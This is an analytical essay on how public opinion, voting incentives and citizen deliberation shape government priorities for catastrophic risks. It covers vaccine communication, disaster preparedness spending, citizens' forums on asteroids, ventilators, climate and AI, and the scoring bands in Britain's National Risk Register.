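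Disclosing a vaccine's bad features made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to take it, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Candour therefore reduced willingness only when the news was bad, and officials then had to choose between persuading more people to accept the vaccine now and keeping the public's trust for later.

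A minister could face the same choice over a pandemic plan. If she admits that hospitals would run out of beds within a month, people may trust her more but have less confidence in the plan. That trust could be valuable in the next emergency, when she may need people to stay at home, but she may have left office by then.

Some non-experimental evidence suggests that evasive messages do lasting harm. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that scientists' and politicians' statements about Covid-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265 people, about 91% blamed incomprehensible communication, and about 61% felt that key information was missing. This survey is much weaker evidence than the experiments, because people aren't always good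 at explaining their own opinions, and someone who already distrusts vaccines may find it natural to blame the government.

### Open procedures

A government can also be open about how it made a decision. The Swedish political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht has studied whether this makes people more willing to accept the decision. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), she and three colleagues gave participants invented accounts of how representatives had made decisions in schools, varying how open the process was.

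Openness did increase acceptance of the procedure, but deciding in private and carefully explaining the decision afterwards generally worked as well as opening the meetings. Open meetings did better only when the discussion came close to a deliberative ideal of people listening to one another and exchanging reasons. The studies of committees also favoured private debate and published reasons, though on quite different grounds.

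Openness may do less to increase public acceptance of decisions about catastrophic risks than of other decisions. In another experiment, *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014), de Fine Licht found that openness helped less when a decision traded human life or wellbeing against money. Many people find such a trade offensive when it is made explicit, as it would be in a published rule that values each year of life at NZ$45,000.

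That is a reason to expect complaints, but it doesn't justify secrecy. People can accept a bad decision, and hiding a rule they would find offensive doesn't stop the government from using it.

### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

Politicians may care more about the next election than about trust in general. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) examined whether American voters reward presidents for spending on disasters. They combined the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in more than 3,000 counties. The spending covered both relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences and planning for earthquakes.

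Some counties always vote for the same party, and some years are good for one party everywhere. Healy and Malhotra removed both effects, so they were essentially testing whether the president's party did unusually well in a county after unusually high spending there.

Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person over the three years before an election, the party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect as large as that of relief.

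These results are observational, and counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party got more relief. Healy and Malhotra took previous votes into account, but a president might also send money to places where the party was already gaining ground for other reasons.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness saves:

1. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%.
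2. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so the reduction was worth about $49.4 million.
3. Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so the 1% increase cost about $6.7 million.
4. Each extra dollar therefore saved about $7.37 in a single cycle.

A flood wall keeps working after the first four-year cycle, although it wears out. Healy and Malhotra assumed 6% annual wear and a 4% interest rate, which together make each cycle's benefit worth about a third less than the one before. The total benefit is then $5.00 + $3.39 + $2.30 and so on, or about $15 for each dollar spent.

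Other writers often repeat the $15 figure, but it is quite uncertain. Statistical error in the first step alone means the saving in a single cycle could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. The $15 is also an average, and the next project may be less useful than those the government has already built. But it includes only damage to property and crops, so any lives saved are an additional benefit. The figure comes from the storms, floods and other disasters of those two decades, and we shouldn't apply it to pandemics or nuclear war.

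Presidents still seem to have a stronger electoral incentive to fund relief than preparedness. In 2000, raising preparedness spending by $1 per person would have cost about $291 million and, on these estimates, left the country about $4 billion better off. Spending the same money on relief would have won roughly 11,000 votes. A president who cared only about re-election would choose relief, and publishing a list of risks that put preparedness first would not change that unless voters read the list and acted on it.

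### Prevention that voters never hear about

Gilens and colleagues reply that voters can't reward preparedness spending that nobody shows them. Television crews film the president handing out aid after a hurricane but rarely film a flood wall before it is needed. If people don't know who paid for the wall, or that it exists, we can't tell from election results whether they value it.

Gilens and colleagues tested how voters respond to spending on prevention and relief by describing four versions of a state governor seeking re-election. The governor had either increased or not increased spending on prevention or on relief. Each increase came with higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Increasing prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. It raised the share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared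 with 1.5 points for relief.

The survey is good evidence that voters don't object to prevention when they know about it. It is weaker evidence that they would reward it in a real election, because it included almost none of the other things they would consider, such as the economy, abortion and whether they liked the candidate.

Referendums provide some evidence from real votes, because the question tells people what they are voting on. Gilens and colleagues found 11 disaster prevention measures that state legislatures had put on general election ballots since 1990. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put on these ballots. With so few cases, the difference means little, but prevention was clearly not unpopular.

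These referendums were votes on spending measures, and the candidates in the research were hypothetical. Georgia Tech's summary of the research, *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), therefore overstates the evidence when it cites the referendums as confirmation that Americans vote for candidates who prioritise prevention. Nicholas Short, one of the researchers, is more careful in the same article. He says a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with an explanation of why it is needed.

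Some of Healy and Malhotra's own results support the reply. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders in preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did about 1.9 percentage points better in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed in other ways.

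Other results fit the reply less well. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but gave no detectable reward for relief that paid for public work such as clearing debris, which anyone living nearby could have seen. They also didn't reward larger preparedness projects, which should have been easier to notice. Perhaps they saw the work but didn't know that the federal government had paid for it. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage to test this. But people may instead be more grateful for money they receive themselves than for a safer town, in which case publicity would help only a little.

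Public attention may also fade. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed, so the true fall was probably smaller, but the wording is unlikely to explain all of it.

Voters seem to notice what officials do after a disaster. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage, but that officials' responses mattered far more. If a president turned down a governor's request for help, the president lost votes and the governor gained them. Voters can easily understand a refusal and see who made it, which is usually not true of a decision not to build a flood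 wall.

Politicians may also misread the public. Gilens and colleagues cite research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who found that American state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than about preparedness. Such legislators have little reason to advertise their preparedness work, so voters don't hear about it and can't reward it, which seems to confirm the legislators' belief. In New Zealand, voters may have had little choice between parties on this issue. Before the 2023 election, researchers asked the five parties in parliament about catastrophic risks, and Nick Wilson said in Scoop's *Will NZ's Next Government Face Up To Future Catastrophic Risks?* that the answers showed inadequate concern about planning for such risks.

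Publicity can influence politicians even before an election. Gilens and colleagues describe an experiment by Mullin and Hansen (2022) in which randomly chosen local officials learned that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. Those officials became more supportive of repairs that would require a large tax increase. Coverage of a failure may therefore persuade officials more than a general statement that floods are a serious risk.

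If ignorance is the main reason that voters don't reward prevention, an ordinary risk register will do little to help, because it doesn't show what the government has done about each risk. A more useful document would show how much the current government has spent on each risk, what the money bought and which recommended projects the government turned down. Researchers could send that information to a random half of the districts in a real election and see whether it changed any votes.

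## Trials in which citizens deliberate about catastrophic risks

The Americans who judged a hypothetical dam in Bechtel and Mannino's survey gave little weight to whether it was good value, but they had little time and nobody to discuss it with. Other researchers and some governments have given people several hours or several weekends, along with briefings and experts to question. Participants in these trials usually learn a lot and often change their minds. It is less certain that anyone will act on their conclusions, and even harder to tell whether their new priorities are better than their old ones.

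### Carnegie Mellon's method for ranking risks

American agencies and states had often compared risks in an improvised way. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, complained that the categories varied widely from one exercise to the next and that nobody had checked whether a second group would produce the same ranking. They developed a standard procedure at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In a later version it works like this:

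1. Researchers choose the risks and the attributes that describe them, such as deaths per year, deaths in the worst single event and economic damage.
2. They summarise each risk in a four-page sheet with the same layout.
3. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the risks alone.
4. Each participant then ranks the attributes by importance, and the researchers use the answers to calculate what that person's ranking of the risks should be.
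5. Participants compare the two rankings and revise their own if they wish.
6. A small group discusses the risks and agrees on a joint ranking.
7. Each participant gives a final ranking, which can differ from the group's.

The calculation in step 4 is useful because it exposes inconsistency. Someone might say that deaths per year matter most but rank anthrax above influenza. She can then change her ranking, or she may realise that she cares about something besides deaths.

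*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) tested the method on 218 professional risk managers, who ranked the dangers facing students at a fictitious middle school. The managers' own rankings were reasonably consistent with the calculated ones, and different groups produced similar results. Consistency and agreement were lower for a set of "high-variance" risks, so the method may suit some risks better than others.

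In autumn 2012 researchers used the method on disasters and terrorism. They recruited 26 members of the public, mostly through online advertisements, and paid them $100 each for a session of five to six hours in Pittsburgh or Santa Monica. The three groups ranked ten hazards to the United States, using 17 attributes. These are seven of the ten:

| Hazard | Place in the average final ranking | Places given by the three groups | Place by expected deaths |
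|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 1 |
| Hurricanes | 2 | 4, 3, 2 | Joint 4 |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 2, 4, 3 | 3 |
| Tornadoes | 4 | 6, 6, 4 | Joint 4 |
| Terrorist nuclear detonation | 5 | 3, 1, 6 | 2 |
| Anthrax attack | 9 | 9, 10, 9 | 6 |
| Cyber-attack on infrastructure | 10 | 10, 9, 10 | 10 |

The researchers measured agreement by the average correlation between two people's rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.77 in one group, from 0.15 to 0.54 in another and from 0.44 to 0.54 in the third, where the change could easily have been chance. Participants said they had felt free to disagree, but their final rankings were closer to the group's ranking than to their own first ones. Everyone had also read the same sheets, so a mistake in a sheet could have misled them all.

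Participants still disagreed about the probability of nuclear terrorism after deliberating. Some thought it unlikely because only a state had ever used a nuclear weapon, while others thought that someone would eventually get hold of one. The experts' estimates also varied more widely for this hazard than for any of the other nine.

*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compared the workshop rankings with a nationally representative survey and found that the workshop rankings were better informed and showed less evidence of bias. This result is encouraging, but the 26 participants were recruited through advertisements and may differ from the public in other ways.

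The Department of Homeland Security paid for the research, but the workshops were a test of the method, and no decision followed. The participants worried more about natural disasters than terrorism, while four of the six main sources of risk in the department's strategic review concerned terrorism. This doesn't show that the department had its priorities wrong, because the ranking can't show where money would do the most good. None of the 17 attributes describes how much it would cost to reduce a risk.

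A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the risks are. Ranking the imaginary country's risks by expected deaths would put the flood one place below the pandemic, although the pandemic's figure is 800 times as high. Analysts at the department faced this problem when they had to decide which threats at the border stood out from the rest. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how they decided that a ranking alone was not enough and added a step to measure the gaps between risks.

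### NASA's asteroid forums

In November 2014, 98 people in Phoenix and 88 in Boston each spent a day advising NASA on asteroids. ECAST, a network of universities, museums and think tanks, organised the events. It chose participants to match the population of each state and limited the number of space enthusiasts, whose views NASA already knew. Participants sat at tables of six to eight with a trained facilitator, watched short films and put questions to NASA's experts.

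*Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015) reports that 88% of participants preferred space telescopes, at about $500 million each, to the existing system or a bigger ground network for finding dangerous asteroids. Participants also considered how to stop an asteroid in ten scenarios, and their most common choice overall was a nuclear explosion. Many chose it reluctantly and only when a very large asteroid was likely to hit, and some rejected it even when the asteroid would destroy the planet.

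NASA also had to decide how to collect asteroid material that it planned to bring into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit. It could either capture a whole small asteroid (Option A) or pick up a boulder from a large one (Option B). Participants preferred B by 76% to 24%, partly because they thought it would teach NASA more about defending the Earth. Support for B ranged from 91% in Boston to 62% in Phoenix. Tomblin and colleagues warn against treating the results as the opinion of the American public, and the large gap between the two cities supports their warning.

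Participants reported learning a great deal. On a scale from 1 ("absolutely agree") to 7 ("absolutely disagree"), their average response to a statement that they knew about the international network for detecting asteroids fell from 3.14 before the event to 1.73 afterwards. Scores changed significantly on nine of the 11 statements about interest and knowledge, but on only five of the 15 about attitudes. These were self-ratings, which are weaker evidence of learning than test results.

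NASA chose Option B in March 2015. Two officials describe the forums' influence differently in Farooque and Kessler (2023), *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?*. Jason Kessler, who ran the programme that paid for the forums, says the results were not part of the final decision criteria, although NASA's leaders asked for a summary. Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer, had expected the public to prefer B, which he considered more logical. He says public support wasn't the deciding factor but was "maybe what pushed it over the threshold". Both accounts suggest that the forums reinforced a choice NASA was already inclined to make.

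The Federation of American Scientists says the forums seem to have helped spur NASA to create its Planetary Defense Coordination Office, which opened in January 2016. The timing fits, but NASA's inspector general had criticised the management of its asteroid work in September 2014, two months before the forums, and that criticism is at least as likely a cause.

The forums could hardly have corrected a poor priority, because nobody asked participants whether to spend the money on telescopes instead of the asteroid mission. They could choose between two versions of the mission. Scientists were divided in 2014 about whether it was worth doing, but Kessler recalls that his team was determined to focus on how to capture an asteroid "rather than on the 'why' or 'what'". The government cancelled the mission in 2017, and NASA has not repeated the exercise. According to Farooque, who coordinates ECAST,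 other federal agencies have since supported larger forums but have not used them to make decisions about their programmes.

### Who should get a ventilator

Between 2012 and 2014, researchers in Maryland asked 324 people at 15 half-day forums what rule hospitals should use to allocate ventilators if there were too few in a severe influenza pandemic. In *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters*, Biddison, Gwon and colleagues (2018) explain that eight forums were for ordinary residents and seven for people who worked in health care or disaster response, so that the professionals wouldn't dominate.

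Participants discussed six principles, which can conflict. Suppose a 70-year-old has an 80% chance of surviving with a ventilator and would then live another 10 years, while a 30-year-old has a 60% chance and would live another 50. A hospital should treat the older patient if it wants to save the most lives, but the younger one if it wants to save the most years of life, since the expected gain is 30 years instead of eight.

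Many lay participants at first tried to avoid the problem by asking whether factories could make more ventilators or patients could share them. Many also objected to taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another with a better chance. *Getting Real* (Elson, Gwon and colleagues, 2021) reports that about half had changed their minds about this by the end, although many still worried that doctors would be biased.

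The project's leaders then wrote guidance for the state, the *Maryland Framework for the Allocation of Scarce Life-sustaining Medical Resources* (Daugherty-Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2017), which only partly followed the views expressed in the forums.

| Principle | Share of participants who ranked it first | Use in the 2017 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Save the most years of life | 37.6% | Lower priority only for patients expected to live less than a year |
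| Favour those most likely to survive the illness | 31.2% | Main basis of the score |
| Favour people valuable to others, such as nurses | 17.2% | Left out, apart from a credit for some pregnant women |
| Favour the young, hold a lottery, or treat people in order of arrival | About 14% between them | Tie-breakers |

Some of the departures had good reasons. Participants had worried that counting years of life would penalise people whose lives were shorter because of racism and poor health care, so the framework uses a one-year horizon. It leaves out value to others because most bioethicists opposed including it. This reason is more awkward, since the forums were meant to find out what the public valued. Elson and colleagues defend the decision by arguing that a community's consensus should inform policy without dictating it.

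The participants also differed from Maryland's population. Organisers recruited them through advertisements and local groups rather than by lottery, and only 12% of the lay participants were Republicans, compared with about a quarter of the state's registered voters. Disability advocates later objected to the use of age as a tie-breaker. Participants may not hear the strongest arguments against a rule if few of the people it would disadvantage take part.

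Maryland's government never adopted the framework. When Covid-19 arrived in March 2020, four large hospital systems, later joined by a fifth, turned the framework into a working plan, which Ehmann, Zink and colleagues set out in *Operational recommendations for scarce resource allocation in a public health crisis*. The governor could have ordered every hospital to follow the plan but chose to hold the plan back until it was needed. The five systems, which ran about half of the state's hospitals, asked people who received drafts not to share them, fearing that hospitals would use different versions. At a small hospital on the Eastern Shore, the director of chaplaincy struggled to find out what her hospital should do if it ran out of equipment.

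This was nearly the opposite of what the participants had asked for, which was rules that were "widely known, transparent, clear, and known ahead of time". The forums did have a lasting influence, since the Maryland Healthcare Ethics Committee Network based its own recommended framework, *Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic* (2022), partly on them. But a public discussion held years before an emergency doesn't help a hospital that can't access the results.

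### Speaking for people not yet born

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues have tried to represent people who will live in 2060, who can't attend a forum, by asking some participants to speak for them. They call this approach "Future Design".

In *Negotiating with the future* (2017), Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues describe a laboratory game in which groups of three chose between two options, one of which paid them more but left less for later groups. When all three members spoke for themselves, 28% of groups chose the option that left more for later groups, compared with 60% when one member was assigned to represent those later groups.

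Experiments in Yahaba, in northern Japan, were closer to real politics. In 2015 and 2016, small groups of residents drew up plans for the town in 2060. Some took part as themselves and others as imaginary residents of 2060, and the two sides then negotiated. Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues report in *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (2019) that more than half of the agreed measures came from the imaginary future residents. The experiments achieved more than most deliberation trials, because the town has since set up an office to use the method in its planning.

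Adding a representative of the future doesn't work everywhere. Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo found that it made little difference among city dwellers in Bangladesh. They got better results by having everybody first imagine being the next generation and then return to the present to decide.

It is hard to say how much this would help with catastrophic risks. In the game, everyone knew exactly how much later groups would lose from each choice, but a resident pretending to live in 2060 knows no more than anyone else about how likely an engineered pandemic is. She may also care more about the future because the organisers told her to. That isn't necessarily a fault, since lawyers do the same for their clients, but it means that the results don't measure how much people think future generations should count.

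### The French climate convention

From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people chosen by lottery met in France's citizens' convention on climate to work out how the country could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially just way. They made 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had made an unusually strong promise to send their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations.

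The share that the government adopted depends heavily on who is counting.

| Count | Share of the 149 proposals |
|---|---|
| Proposals Macron said he accepted, June 2020 | 98% |
| Adopted unchanged or in a modified form, according to the environmental news site Reporterre, March 2021 | 47% |
| Adopted unchanged, according to Reporterre | 10% |

The proposal on domestic flights shows how the counts can differ. The convention wanted to end flights on routes where a train took less than four hours, but the law that parliament passed in 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours, which affected far fewer routes. A minister could count the proposal as adopted, while a member of the convention could call it a broken promise. Counting proposals also gives a small rule about advertising the same weight as a plan to renovate every building in the country. In February 2021, the members rated the government's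 response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

Even the lowest of these counts, 10%, means that about 15 of the 149 measures were adopted. Some of them might have become law anyway, though, and a high rate of adoption wouldn't prove that the proposals were good. The convention chose not to propose a carbon tax, which many economists consider one of the cheapest ways to cut emissions. Its members had reason to avoid one, since a rise in fuel tax had set off the "yellow vest" protests the year before. A critic could say that they gave up a better policy for a popular one, and a supporter could reply that an unpopular tax wouldn't cut emissions if the government soon abandoned it.

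### Deliberation on AI

Several governments and companies have asked members of the public about artificial intelligence, mostly about its everyday uses.

In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen people and invited about 450 of the respondents to deliberate online about advertisements in which criminals used AI to make celebrities seem to recommend fraudulent investments. Participants strongly supported making online platforms verify who was paying for an advertisement, and in July Taiwan's legislature passed a law that required this. Few mini-publics have produced a result so quickly. It helped that the ministry wanted to act, that the victims were voters and that hardly anyone defended the fraud.

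Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty randomly selected people met over three weekends between February and April 2024 and produced nine broad messages about how Europe should use and govern AI. The European Parliament had approved the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, before the panel finished, so the messages came too late to change it.

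Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a deliberative poll about chatbot design, with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The results, published in April 2024, showed that participants generally thought it acceptable for a chatbot to draw on a user's past conversations or behave like a human, as long as users knew about it. A second forum that autumn, in countries including India and Nigeria, dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Meta chose both topics and was free to ignore the results.

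These exercises show that ordinary people can discuss AI sensibly, but they are weak evidence of how the same people would handle a question such as how much risk of catastrophe a company may take when it trains a new model. A panel can examine fraudulent advertisements because they already exist. The probability of an AI catastrophe is more like that of nuclear terrorism, on which the American groups could not agree.

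### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Hélène Landemore wants citizens to take on that harder question. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay she wrote with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

The essay appeared on September 23, eleven days after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower improvement in AI models. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly agreed. Landemore and Tang argue that agreement among executives isn't enough, because the companies fear one another, as do the American and Chinese governments. They compare the situation to a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone keeps to the plan, but each can leave at any time to catch a hare. Nobody prefers the hare, so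 a hunter leaves only if he expects the others to.

An assembly would have to make companies confident that their rivals will slow down if they do. With invented payoffs, for example, a company that values a shared slowdown at 10, racing at 6 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone at 0 should slow down only if it is more than 60% confident that its rival will too. Landemore and Tang think this confidence could come from inspectors who can verify what companies are doing and from a witness whom all sides believe. Inspectors who work for the companies and judge them against thresholds the companies chose would not reassure a rival government, and the assembly is meant to be more credible.

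This depends on the companies and governments really preferring a shared slowdown. If a company thought racing ahead of a rival who had slowed down was worth 12, it would race even if it were certain the rival had stopped, and no witness could change its decision. The companies' public statements fit the stag hunt, but a company that preferred to race could easily say the same things.

An assembly would also rely on the inspectors for its facts, since its members couldn't tell whether a company was secretly training a larger model. The members would judge what pace of AI development is too fast, and they wouldn't profit from the answer. But it is far from clear that the Chinese or American government would trust a randomly chosen group of foreigners more than its own intelligence service.

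The Citizens' Track on AI is a more modest campaign, supported by groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly. It aims to make community assemblies and global deliberation a regular part of international AI governance. In July 2026 it launched a white paper and then published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies. Local meetings are cheaper than a global assembly and could begin without anyone's permission. The campaign will still need a way to get the meetings' conclusions to decision-makers, which was the difficulty in Maryland.

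### The Odyssean Process

The Odyssean Institute also supports the Citizens' Track. Its own planning procedure, the Odyssean Process, has three parts:

1. A varied panel of experts scans the horizon for threats and trends, and judges how likely and how serious they are.
2. Analysts model how different policies would perform across many possible futures.
3. A citizens' assembly of about 100 people, chosen by lottery, considers the results, says what it values and decides what to recommend.

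The modelling uses a family of techniques called decision-making under deep uncertainty, which are meant for problems where experts can't agree on the probabilities. Analysts don't try to find the best plan for the most likely future. They look for one that does tolerably well in most of them. Here is an invented example, showing the deaths that two pandemic plans would avert:

| | If the next pandemic is influenza | If it is a coronavirus |
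|---|---|---|
| Specialised influenza plan | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Flexible plan | 70,000 | 60,000 |

The influenza plan averts more deaths on average than the flexible plan only if the chance of influenza is above about 65%. An assembly can use this threshold without knowing the exact probability. It can ask the experts whether they are confident that the chance is above 65%, and choose the flexible plan if they aren't. It can also decide how much it minds the risk of the 5,000 outcome, which is a question of value.

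When the Institute presented its white paper on an online forum in 2023, a reader named James asked how much the whole process would improve decisions, which parts a government could drop if short of time, and whether anyone had tested it on past decisions to see what would have changed. He pointed out that officials often consult experts badly because they are in a hurry, and that a longer procedure wouldn't fix that. He said other ways of improving judgment had already done well in experiments, and people complained that even those took too much time.

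James also doubted that citizens would help. The Institute's examples of successful assemblies concerned moral issues such as abortion. He argued that the public already has a large say in British planning decisions, and that the results have been bad because residents notice the building site next door more than the wider benefits of new housing.

The Institute replied that a government should do this work before an emergency, while a delay of a few months matters little, and that analysts could save time by reusing existing models. It said that deciding whom to protect and which risks to run was also a moral question. Asked for evidence, it acknowledged that "no one has combined all three components yet", though others had combined some of them. Dutch planners, for example, had used modelling under deep uncertainty to prepare their river defences for the coming decades.

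The answer about time is convincing for most priorities, because governments set them years ahead. The comparison with planning is also weaker than it looks, because people who turn up to oppose a housing estate choose to take part and mostly live nearby, whereas few people picked by a national lottery would live next to any particular site. But people picked by lottery might still give too little weight to those not yet born.

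His first question went unanswered. The Institute does not seem to have published a trial of the full process since then. Until somebody runs one, the success of each part separately is fairly weak evidence about the whole, and the parts could even interfere with each other. Another reader worried that ordinary people would be unable to check the models, so whoever built them could steer the assembly unnoticed. He suggested giving the citizens competing models from several teams. The Institute said it would have citizens discuss their values before they saw the experts' findings. That would protect those values from early influence but wouldn't help anyone find a mistake in the code.

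Cost is another obstacle. The Federation of American Scientists gives rough estimates from past exercises of $20,000 for a citizens' jury and $5.5 million for a citizens' assembly, and the Odyssean Process would also need expert panels and modellers. That is very little compared with a national pandemic budget, so even a small improvement in priorities could justify the expense, but it would be hard to justify if the procedure made no difference.

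### Measuring better priorities

James's question about how much decisions would improve applies to the other trials too. Researchers have mostly measured outcomes that are easier to observe, such as knowledge, changes of opinion, agreement and satisfaction. Rethink Priorities' *Deliberation may improve decision-making*, a review of the wider research, finds evidence that deliberation encourages people to reason from facts and, with the right prompts, to think about the long term. It also warns that researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished, and that some studies have found no benefit or even worse decisions. In one Europe-wide deliberative poll, only 28% of the participants examined gave sophisticated reasons and also listened respectfully.

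Participants' knowledge, agreement and satisfaction can all increase while their priorities get worse. People can learn a lot about asteroids and then want to spend too much on them. A group can agree because its members have corrected one another's mistakes or because a confident speaker has worn them down. Participants may be satisfied only because the day was interesting and the staff were kind.

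Researchers could run a better test that would not be very expensive. They could give people a budget to spend on programmes against invented risks, with figures for how much harm each programme would prevent. Some groups would deliberate, while others would read the same briefing and vote without discussion. Every participant would first choose a criterion, such as deaths averted over 50 years, and the researchers would score each group's budget by the criterion its members preferred. This would let them measure poor prioritisation without imposing their own values. They could also plant a mistake in the briefing, such as a probability ten times too high, and see which groups caught it.

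Trials that use invented risks would need many groups, because people at the same table influence one another. Two hundred people at 20 tables provide closer to 20 independent results than 200. Success with invented risks wouldn't guarantee success with real ones, for which nobody has the right figures. But if groups that deliberated couldn't spot a tenfold error or a programme that was plainly poor value, there would be little reason to expect them to do better with a real budget.

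## Published national risk registers in Britain and New Zealand

In September 2017 the British government published a risk register containing a figure that turned out to be about 2,000 times too low. Anyone could read it for more than two years before a pandemic exposed the error. The way officials produce the register and how much of their reasoning they publish help explain why the figure lasted.

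### From secret assessment to public register

The Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government, runs a classified exercise called the National Security Risk Assessment. Since 2008 it has also published a shorter version, the National Risk Register. In *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a report on the first year of a programme to prepare the country for emergencies, the Cabinet Office describes roughly this process:

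1. Officials consult experts inside and outside government about which risks to include.
2. Each risk gets an owner, known as the lead government department. The health department owns pandemics, for example.
3. The owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario and estimates its likelihood and impact.
4. Panels of experts, each with an independent chair, challenge the estimates.
5. The Cabinet Office publishes a version without the most sensitive material.

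The worst-case rule exists for consistency. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat (2024), which used to run the exercise, explained in a document released by the Covid-19 Inquiry that officials might otherwise compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another.

But the scenario also has to be plausible, so owners leave out versions they consider highly unlikely. Those versions can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose a laboratory has a 1% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people and a 0.01% chance of one that kills 10 million. The smaller accident accounts for 10 expected deaths and the larger one for 1,000. An owner who leaves out the larger accident as too unlikely has excluded 99% of the expected deaths before anyone scores the risk.

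The department that owns a risk also scores it. Its staff know the subject, but the department would have to pay to reduce the risk, so it might prefer a low score that demands little work or a high one that helps it argue with the Treasury. The expert panels are a check on this. According to Professional Security's *Resilience to severe space weather*, the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits the government for Parliament, found that the guidance for lead departments neither explained what processes to follow nor set minimum standards.

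### The bands and the matrix

Officials score each scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, then plot it on a matrix.

| Score | Chance of the scenario happening | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

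The likelihood bands come from the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), and the bands for deaths and cost from its *National Risk Register* (2025). Officials appear to have kept the same scale for deaths in 2026, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives 200 deaths as the upper limit for a "moderate" risk in the new edition, which matches a score of 3. Deaths and cost are only part of the impact score, which combines seven kinds of harm into one number, including disruption to essential services and damage to the environment.

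The top band for deaths has no upper limit. A risk with a 1% chance of killing 2,000 people has 20 expected deaths, and one with a 1% chance of killing 800,000 has 8,000. Both score 5 for deaths, and if their other harms are similar, they will share a cell. The lower bands grow about fivefold at each step. If officials had continued the pattern, 2,000 deaths would still score 5, but 800,000 would score 9.

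The three risks from the imaginary country show how this can mislead.

| | Flood | Pandemic | New technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance over five years | 41% | 9.6% | 0.5% |
| Likelihood score | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Deaths if it happens | 50 | 200,000 | 10 million |
| Score for deaths | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Expected deaths a year | 5 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

The technology's expected deaths are two and a half times the pandemic's, but the pandemic looks clearly worse on the scores alone because it is rated more likely and has the same impact score.

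Another problem is that officials assess the likelihood of accidents and natural disasters over five years but attacks over two, because the threat from attackers can change quickly. If a natural disaster and an attack each have a 2% chance of happening in any year, the disaster has a 9.6% chance over five years and scores 4, while the attack has a 4% chance over two years and scores 3. The reason for the shorter period is sensible, but in this case the common scale doesn't allow the "like-for-like comparison" that the UK government says it does.

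Some of the most sensitive risks appear only in groups, and each group is given the average of its risks' scores. If one attack in a group would kill five people (score 1) and another would kill 5,000 (score 5), the group scores 3, the band for 41 to 200 deaths. But the average number of deaths is about 2,500, which would score 5.

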